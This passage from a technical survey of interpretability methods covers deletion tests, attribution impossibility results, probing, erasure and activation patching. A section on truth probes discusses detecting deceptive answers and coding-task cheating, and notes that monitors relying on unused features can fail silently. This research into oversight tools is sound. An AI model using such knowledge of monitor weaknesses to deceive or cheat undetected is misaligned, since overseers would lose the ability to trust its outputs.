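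Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Taking the variance of the scores from many noisy copies of an image, or averaging their squares, did much better. Averaging the scores without squaring them did worse than using a single copy.

These results are weaker evidence against the basic methods than they seem, because ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. Suppose an image contains two equally good clues and the original network uses only one. Removing that clue would ruin the original network's prediction, but a retrained network could learn to use the other and lose no accuracy, so a faithful explanation would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognised the problem of redundant inputs and suggested looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once all the redundant clues are removed, but this does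 not show which clue the original network used.

A method can also score well without revealing anything about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with images of two independent pixels in which the label always equals the first pixel. A procedure that always marks the first pixel as important, regardless of what the network used, gets a perfect score because removing that pixel leaves nothing to predict the label from.

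The same weakness appeared in practice. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. ROAR seems to give better scores to heat maps that highlight solid patches, since deleting a patch removes a whole part of an object. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was deleted, but 28% accurate when the deleted half was a random rectangle.

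### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer from attribution scores alone. For example, a loan applicant rated by a bank's model might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. The theorem covers complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

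The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally qualify.

The theorem applies to any rule that uses the scores to tell apart two ways the model might behave near the example, such as its output rising or falling with income. The rule's worst-case accuracy on rising models and its worst-case accuracy on falling ones can't add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss gives.

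Two models can get the same importance score for an input even though they respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose each model f has one input, the example is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). As x goes from 0.9 to 1.1, model A's output rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and model B's falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and both outputs equal 1 at the example. We can choose each function freely outside that range, so let both equal 1 at x = 0. Both scores are then 1 − 1 = 0, although increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. By choosing a different value at the baseline, we could give either model any score. With more inputs, the same construction works on models where only one input has any effect.

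These are worst cases, and training may not produce such functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data but were also near random on images.

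The image result is hard to apply to ordinary use, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read a heat map by region. The experiments also included no language models. The theorem does not directly cover deleting a word, because its proof needs an input with more than a few possible values, and a word is either present or absent. But a similar failure occurs in the review, where "bad" scores −0.5 under both integrated gradients and SHAP. Anyone who used the sign to predict the effect of deleting the word would get the direction wrong.

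The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attribution. The common methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. Complete scores still divide up the total change in output from the baseline, but they shouldn't be treated as predictions about nearby inputs. Users can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect at least 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too steeply.

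### Disagreement among methods and among tests

Someone trying to explain a single prediction from a single model often gets different answers from different methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared how far methods agree on the most important features, their order and their signs. It found that the methods often disagreed and that practitioners often used ad hoc rules to choose between them.

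We can't simply choose the method with the best faithfulness score, because the tests of faithfulness disagree too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such tests on tabular classification and finds that they don't agree on which explanations are most faithful. We should expect this if the tests, like comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measure different properties. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another should therefore come with a description of what was removed, what replaced it and how the change in output was measured.

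### Tests on large language models

Recent work on large language models still relies mainly on deletion tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests attributions on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It measures comprehensiveness by setting the highest-scoring words to zero and checking whether the probability of the answer falls. It measures sufficiency by setting all the other words to zero and checking whether the probability stays high. As in earlier deletion tests, the altered inputs are unlike normal text.

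Attribution is harder when a model writes out its reasoning, because a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence through those steps instead of linking the answer directly to the prompt. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this improved all five attribution methods it was combined with, by an average of 11% on two question-answering datasets and 16% on mathematics. The scores come from deletion tests, so they show that the method finds words whose removal changes the output, but not that it has reconstructed the reasoning.

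Some deletion tests can favor methods that give higher scores on average, because they keep or remove each word at random, with a probability set by its attribution score. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.3, the test would keep about 60 words of a 100-word prompt for the first method and about 30 for the second. The first may then appear more faithful only because the model has more text to work with. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by comparing methods at the same expected share of words kept.

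A large model can also fill in deleted information from what it learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deletes the source sentences that supposedly led a model to write a particular statement in a biography. The effect is limited whichever attribution method selects the sentences, because the model can still write plausible text without them. If it still gives the right birthplace after the deletion, it may have ignored the source sentence the first time, or it may have used that sentence then and its training now. This is overdetermination again, as with h1 and h2 in the toy network, except that one of the causes is outside the prompt, so deleting source sentences can't remove it.

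### Training models to handle missing words

Retraining after each deletion changes the model under study. Madsen and colleagues instead train the model once so that it can handle any deletion. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch of examples intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. Masked inputs are therefore no longer off-distribution. Across 16 datasets, this training did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on complete texts, and a statistical test generally found no sign that the masked inputs were abnormal for the model.

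They then masked each text step by step, starting with the words an attribution method ranked highest, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from masking random words. The scores below measure the area between the two accuracy curves. Higher is better, and a negative score means the method did worse than random masking.

| Method | Film reviews (SST2) | Questions about short stories (bAbI-2) |
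|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one word at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Searching for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Integrated gradients did far worse than one-word masking on film reviews but equally well on the stories, so a method's score on one task doesn't reliably predict its score on another. The masking methods have an advantage because the test measures the effect of masking. The search in the last row optimises the test score directly, so its lead isn't independent evidence that it is faithful in any wider sense.

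*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a model's main training. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learns by filling in masked words, so it is trained on masked inputs from the start. The paper counts an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for that intervention. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The loss in performance therefore seems modest, but the method doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

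The score for an input word is the change in the output when a mask replaces the word. This removes the main confound in deletion tests, but words that work together still have to be masked together, like h1 and h2 in the toy network. In the review, the separate scores of 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad" add up to 4, but masking both words would lower the rating by only 1.

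## Does decoding information from a model's activations show that the model uses it?

Input attribution scores the words of the input, while probing examines the activations inside the model. According to Barez and colleagues, probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in neural networks. Finding information in a network does not establish that the network uses it.

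### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations contain the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. We run thousands of labelled sentences through the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and save the activation vector h at a chosen layer and position. A linear probe then computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe converts the score into a probability that the subject is plural, and training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels more probable. If w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and h = (2, 1), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

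We then test the probe on new sentences and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. An accuracy of 93% is impressive if guessing that label gives 50%, but much less so if it gives 86%.

Even a probe that does much better than guessing can be misleading. It may have memorised the right label for each word, using the activations for little more than identifying the word. Or the activations may encode the property without the rest of the model using it, just as the toy network doesn't use h3.

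### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures memorisation by giving probes a meaningless version of the real task. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so every "cat" might be labelled 12 and every "ran" 37. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

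| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicts random labels almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. The linear probe does as well on the real task and memorises less, although its 71.2% accuracy on random labels still indicates a lot of memorisation.

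Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that word identity is easier to decode there.

A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed for, so researchers must match it to their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by reading an activation's position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above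 a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

### The case for the strongest probe

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite: always use the most accurate probe available. They defined the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations R reduce our uncertainty about a property T:

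I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T before we see the activation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. We can't measure H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction loss is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information about T in the activation, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English parts of speech, H(T) is about 3.61 bits. A strong probe on BERT, a 2018 Google model, had an average loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

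On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode the property. Pimentel and colleagues also asked why memorisation should count against a probe, since people have to memorise words too. Random labels are a strange comparison, because they remove real ambiguities such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb.

Their argument implies, as they pointed out, that if no two sentences produce the same activations, a perfect probe would tell us about English rather than BERT. Processing a sentence can't add information to it, so BERT's activations would contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Their probes found more information about parts of speech in BERT than in fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical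 relations between words, BERT's advantage was at most 12%.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should try to measure how easy a property is to extract. This gives simple probes a better justification, because attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so later layers could easily pick up information that a linear probe can read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease by counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts, so memorising thousands of words adds to a probe's total.

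Control tasks can also give misleading results. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The control assumes that random labels are unrelated to anything in the activations, so any success in learning them must come from the probe. The paper questions that assumption.

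### Properties a model has no use for

However well we design a probe, it can't show whether the model uses the information decoded from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer.

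They then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one of their networks, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for probes that detected whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were learned earlier from other text. When the same network started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%. But that was still above chance, and it was again nearly the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

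Ravichander and colleagues found an even clearer case in an artificial task, where networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on networks with smaller activation vectors, so a network may keep useless information partly because it has room for it.

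These experiments tested small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, under conditions chosen to make a property useless. They prove that a property can be decodable even when the model doesn't need it, but not how often this happens in an ordinary language model.

### Erasing a property

A more direct test is to erase the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If w has length 1, we can remove everything that a linear probe reads by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along w:

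h′ = h − (w · h) w

In the earlier example, w · h is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which means a probability of 50%. This operation, called projection, gives every activation a score of 0.

A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a second probe on the projected activations, removes its directions too, and repeats until linear probes do barely better than guessing.

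Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to erase six properties from BERT's final layer, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. In the experiments below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
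|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words. When Elazar and colleagues erased the broad part-of-speech categories from its activations, accuracy fell by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. They repeated the experiment with the predicted word hidden. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and BERT sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

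The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered for the other properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure must have removed something else as well.

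Phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer are the clearest case of unused information. Probes decode them with over 80% accuracy, but erasing them didn't hurt word prediction at all. When the word to be predicted was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did make prediction less accurate, so BERT may use them earlier.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to word prediction (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study covers only six properties, and some are much easier to guess than others. If we rank the properties by how much the probe improves on guessing, the rank correlation with the fall in word prediction when each is removed is about 0.77. That figure is also unreliable, because INLP removes more directions for properties with many labels, which also tend to be harder to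 guess. The individual results are more informative than either correlation.

INLP also removes only the information a linear probe can read, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about broad part-of-speech categories from one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

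### All of a property and nothing else

An erasure experiment is easiest to interpret if it removes all of one property and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.

They tested BERT on sentences with the verb left blank, such as "the boy with the keys ___". They tried to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of the nearer noun, "keys". They judged the result with separate validation probes, trained on different data in which the two nouns' numbers varied independently.

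An intervention meant to make the subject plural has a completeness of 0.9 if the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%. If the intervention is meant to erase number, the probe should give each option 50%. A probe that still gives "singular" 80% is 0.3 from that target, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the validation probe's reading of "keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low. The results below are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

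| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push the activation across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: erase the property by projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Stronger interventions eventually damage other properties, and no method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep did best in the last three layers, and methods based on nonlinear probes did best in the first nine. This suggests that BERT may store grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers.

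AlterRep and INLP use the same linear probes, so their scores must differ because of how each method uses those probes. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure is an ill-defined goal here. An English subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence would produce an activation that lacks grammatical number. An erased activation is therefore off-distribution, and the validation probe, trained only on normal activations, may be inaccurate on it. INLP's low completeness could partly be a measurement error.

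BERT's behaviour provides some independent evidence. It normally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and in most settings AlterRep reduced this to almost zero. But this test intervened at the final layer, just before BERT chooses the verb. A direction that separates singular from plural subjects there may be the same one that separates the verb forms "locks" and "lock".

A probe's boundary also may not match how the model uses a property, as Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. Instead of using a probe, their method changes the activation along the gradient of a logit difference, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". It was more reliable than earlier methods on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M by the same two criteria, but it seems better suited to controlling a model than to explaining one. The method chooses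 whichever change most increases this difference, so a switch from "is" to "are" is not evidence that the model normally relies on the subject's number at that point.

### Which features does a truth probe read?

Safety researchers now train probes to detect whether a statement is true or whether a model is being deceptive. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined one such truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 Google model. The model judged factual statements about topics such as cities and inventors, under instructions to answer deceptively. The probe, a single direction in layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

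They used an SAE to break each activation into 16,384 possible features. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

They then ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the absolute value of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The other used the gradient of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, and the top 200 had 22. This overlap of about 12% is small, though far more than the 0.6 and 2.4 features expected by chance.

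Next, they ablated features by subtracting them from the activation, and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False". They compared features near the top of both rankings with equal numbers of features that only the probe ranked highly and of random features. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones.

The 27% comes from a set of 54 shared features, and a set of 16 flipped 13%. The advantage was also smaller in the robustness checks. Across five resamples of the data, with 23 features in each set, the rates were 10.5% for shared, 5.9% for probe-only and 1.0% for random features. With features chosen on half the data and tested on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Shared features always had the highest rate and random features the lowest, but shared features beat probe-only ones by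 a factor of two or less.

An ablation could also flip answers by breaking the model. Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that every output was still either "True" or "False". This is a weak test of coherence, but they also showed that the damage was limited. Ablating 16 shared features removed 5.7% of the activation's length, while ablating the 16 features closest to the probe removed 13.9% and flipped fewer answers.

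The flips lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%, so they did not make it more honest. Of the 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 were from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a truth signal that had supported "True". But they chose the shared features partly for their effect on the score for "True", so some of these features may promote that word regardless of whether the model represents the statement as true.

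The paper's title also suggests a wider gap than its results show. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. Finding the responsible features from the probe's weights alone failed because this method ignores how active each feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. Ablating 16 features chosen by both alignment and activation flipped 17.6% of answers. Ablating the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4%, no better than choosing features by the probe's weights.

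Nearly all of this evidence concerns one model, one layer, one SAE and one true-or-false task. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a second probe, which detects cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of this probe's signal, so its features could not explain what information the probe used.

### When a readable direction changes the output

Other work suggests that the gap between decoding and causal effect varies with the model and subject matter. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as which country a city belongs to. They found directions for each category and tested whether these identified the correct category from the activation. They then subtracted the direction for France from the activation for "Paris" and added the direction for Germany. The intervention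 counted as successful if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

In Llama 3.2 3B, high decoding accuracy mostly came with high intervention success. For facts about people, decoding was 92% accurate and 69% of interventions worked. In Qwen3 14B, decoding was 80% accurate for animals and other organisms, but only 12% of interventions worked. For research topics, decoding was 53% to 69% accurate across all four models, but only 12% to 19% of interventions worked.

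A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the researchers may have used the wrong direction. Averaged over the five subject areas, directions from an ordinary linear classifier changed 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions as intended, while Sakata and colleagues' method changed 56%. A test using only the classifier would therefore have underestimated the effect.

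The information may also be mixed with other things the model needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested models trained on both images and text. One of them, BAGEL, has separate pathways for generating and understanding images. Ablating one direction from the generation pathway mainly harmed spatial reasoning about text. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but the ablations tried there damaged performance broadly. The model may still use that information, but the researchers found no way to remove it selectively.

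Copies of the same information can hide its importance too, as with h1 and h2 in the toy network.

### Probes as detectors and as guides

These objections matter little if we only want to detect something. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and in the toy network we can read x from h3 as well as from h1. A probe can also reveal information that a model's answers do not. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answer in the same run, on questions about which of two things causes the other. The probe can read the causal direction from the activations even when the answer does not express it.

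A detector does need its correlation to hold wherever people use it. Tiwari and colleagues cite a case in which highly accurate probes picked up the format of the task instead of the kind of reasoning they were meant to detect. Relying on a property the model doesn't use is also risky, because further training could change that property without affecting behaviour. For example, h3 could stop copying x without changing the toy network's outputs, and a monitor that relied on h3 would fail without warning.

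A probe that detects a property well may still be a poor explanation of the model. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a standard logistic-regression probe for their truth task, with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features with the largest weights changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties. Any of these versions might work as a detector, but their weights can't all show which features the model uses.

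Probes can also help researchers decide where to intervene. A model has far too many possible directions for researchers to test them all, and the ones they find by decoding are much better candidates than random ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues' directions changed 56% of predictions as intended, while random directions of the same size changed 0.14%.

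## Does swapping activations between runs reveal the model's own mechanism?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses it. Patching an activation can change the output as expected through a route that the model never normally uses. So researchers can be wrong when they conclude from the expected change, as they often do, that they have found part of the model's normal mechanism.

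### A patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs. For the store sentence they would be:

1. Clean run: give the model "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and save its activations.
2. Counterfactual run: change the giver to Mary and record the output.
3. Patched run: repeat the counterfactual run, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. The model then recomputes everything that depends on it.

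Suppose the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the counterfactual run and −1 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

(patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (−1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.375

The patch restored 37.5% of the gap, a score of 0.375. A score of 0 would mean it restored nothing, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean logit difference. Researchers repeat the patched run for each component they want to compare.

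This direction, denoising, tests whether the component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. It is sufficient only in combination with the rest of the model, which still processes everything the two sentences share. Patching the last position's whole vector after the final layer would give a score of exactly 1, but would show only that the model computes its output from that vector.

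Noising tests necessity by putting the counterfactual activation into the clean run. We measure the fall in the logit difference as a share of the same gap. If the difference falls from 4 to 3, the effect is 1/8. As with h1 in the toy network, a small fall doesn't mean that the component is inactive.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Ablation results depend on what replaces the activation. Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 on the store sentence, 4 on the counterfactual sentence and 5 on average. Zero ablation changes it to 0, mean ablation to 5, and counterfactual ablation to 4.

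Zero ablation removes both the information that varies between sentences and the constant 5, which later layers may rely on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results on the indirect object task, so they used mean ablation.

Mean ablation removes whatever varies among the averaged sentences and keeps whatever they share. In every indirect object sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol. An average can also be a value that never normally occurs in the model, such as 5 if the number in our example is always either 4 or 6.

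Counterfactual ablation uses an activation the model actually produces, but it removes only the information that differs between the two sentences. If the same name comes first in both, the patch can't reveal which components encode which name is first.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools to explain how GPT-2 Small completes the store sentence. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of their sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They started at the output and worked backwards, asking at each step which heads directly affected the ones they had already found.

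Ordinary patching can't show which connections carry an effect, because a changed activation affects every later layer. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections. For example, they could change what a later head received from an earlier one without changing the earlier head's direct contribution to the model's output.

Their circuit contains 26 attention heads. On the store sentence, its main steps are:

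1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads do the same job by a different route, using information that previous token heads supply.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John".
3. The name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

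The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over if the ordinary ones fail.

Several kinds of evidence support the description of the name movers. Path patching showed that they directly raise the logit difference, and their attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59. Wang and colleagues also passed the vectors for individual names through each head's weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

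The circuit implies that GPT-2 Small suppresses the repeated name rather than working out who the giver is. Both procedures give the same answer on ordinary sentences, so Wang and colleagues wrote examples in which an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", comes just before John gives something away. John is still the only giver, but both names are now repeated. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these examples, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors.

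This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted mistakes on a kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues hadn't used to find the circuit. But the model still preferred the right name in most of these sentences, and they could not fully explain how.

They also tested the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's. This test left all the MLP blocks in place, although the model can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is ablated. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so choosing by this score alone would favour the less complete explanation.

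To check completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the logit differences of the two. These stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the set of heads that would separate the two most, the logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart. Parts of the model outside the circuit must therefore be able to affect performance on the task substantially.

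### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now doing the copying, and the researchers named the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers. The rest behaved differently, for example by attending to both names equally and copying both.

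In the toy network, h2 does the same thing whether or not we remove h1, but the backup heads' contribution changes after the ablation. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, and ablating them makes other heads add 2.8 more than usual. The total then falls by only 0.2. That figure correctly measures how much the output depends on the name movers, but it understates their normal contribution by a factor of 15. Self-repair may also partly explain why, in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, removing one name mover had a much smaller effect than inserting its activation.

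*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) showed that backup behaviour can also hide a component's importance on other tasks in large language models. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 Small developed backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring a head's direct effect on the output, as path patching does, or by ablating the backups too. Neither is easy unless they already know roughly how the circuit works.

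### Choosing the corruption and the measure

Zhang and Nanda tested how much patching results depend on the experimenter's choices, using the indirect object circuit and several other tasks. They created the second run either by swapping a word for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", or by adding large random noise to the word's vector, and compared the results.

In one experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, researchers patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL in groups of five neighbouring layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise to corrupt the prompts, but much more weakly when they swapped words instead. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, however, because word swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

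Noise also seems to disrupt the mechanism under study. In normal runs, the name movers gave the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" reversed the roles of the two names. With noise, the name movers divided their attention almost equally between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads. This recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). They regard this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model off-distribution.

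The results also depend on which words change. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching single heads detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method detected all three.

Measuring behaviour by probability can also miss components. One attention head, a negative name mover, lowers the score of the right name. But that name's probability averaged only 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so no patch could reduce that average by more than 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, short of the detection cutoff of about −0.027. The logit difference has no such floor and did detect the head. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference, together with word swaps where possible.

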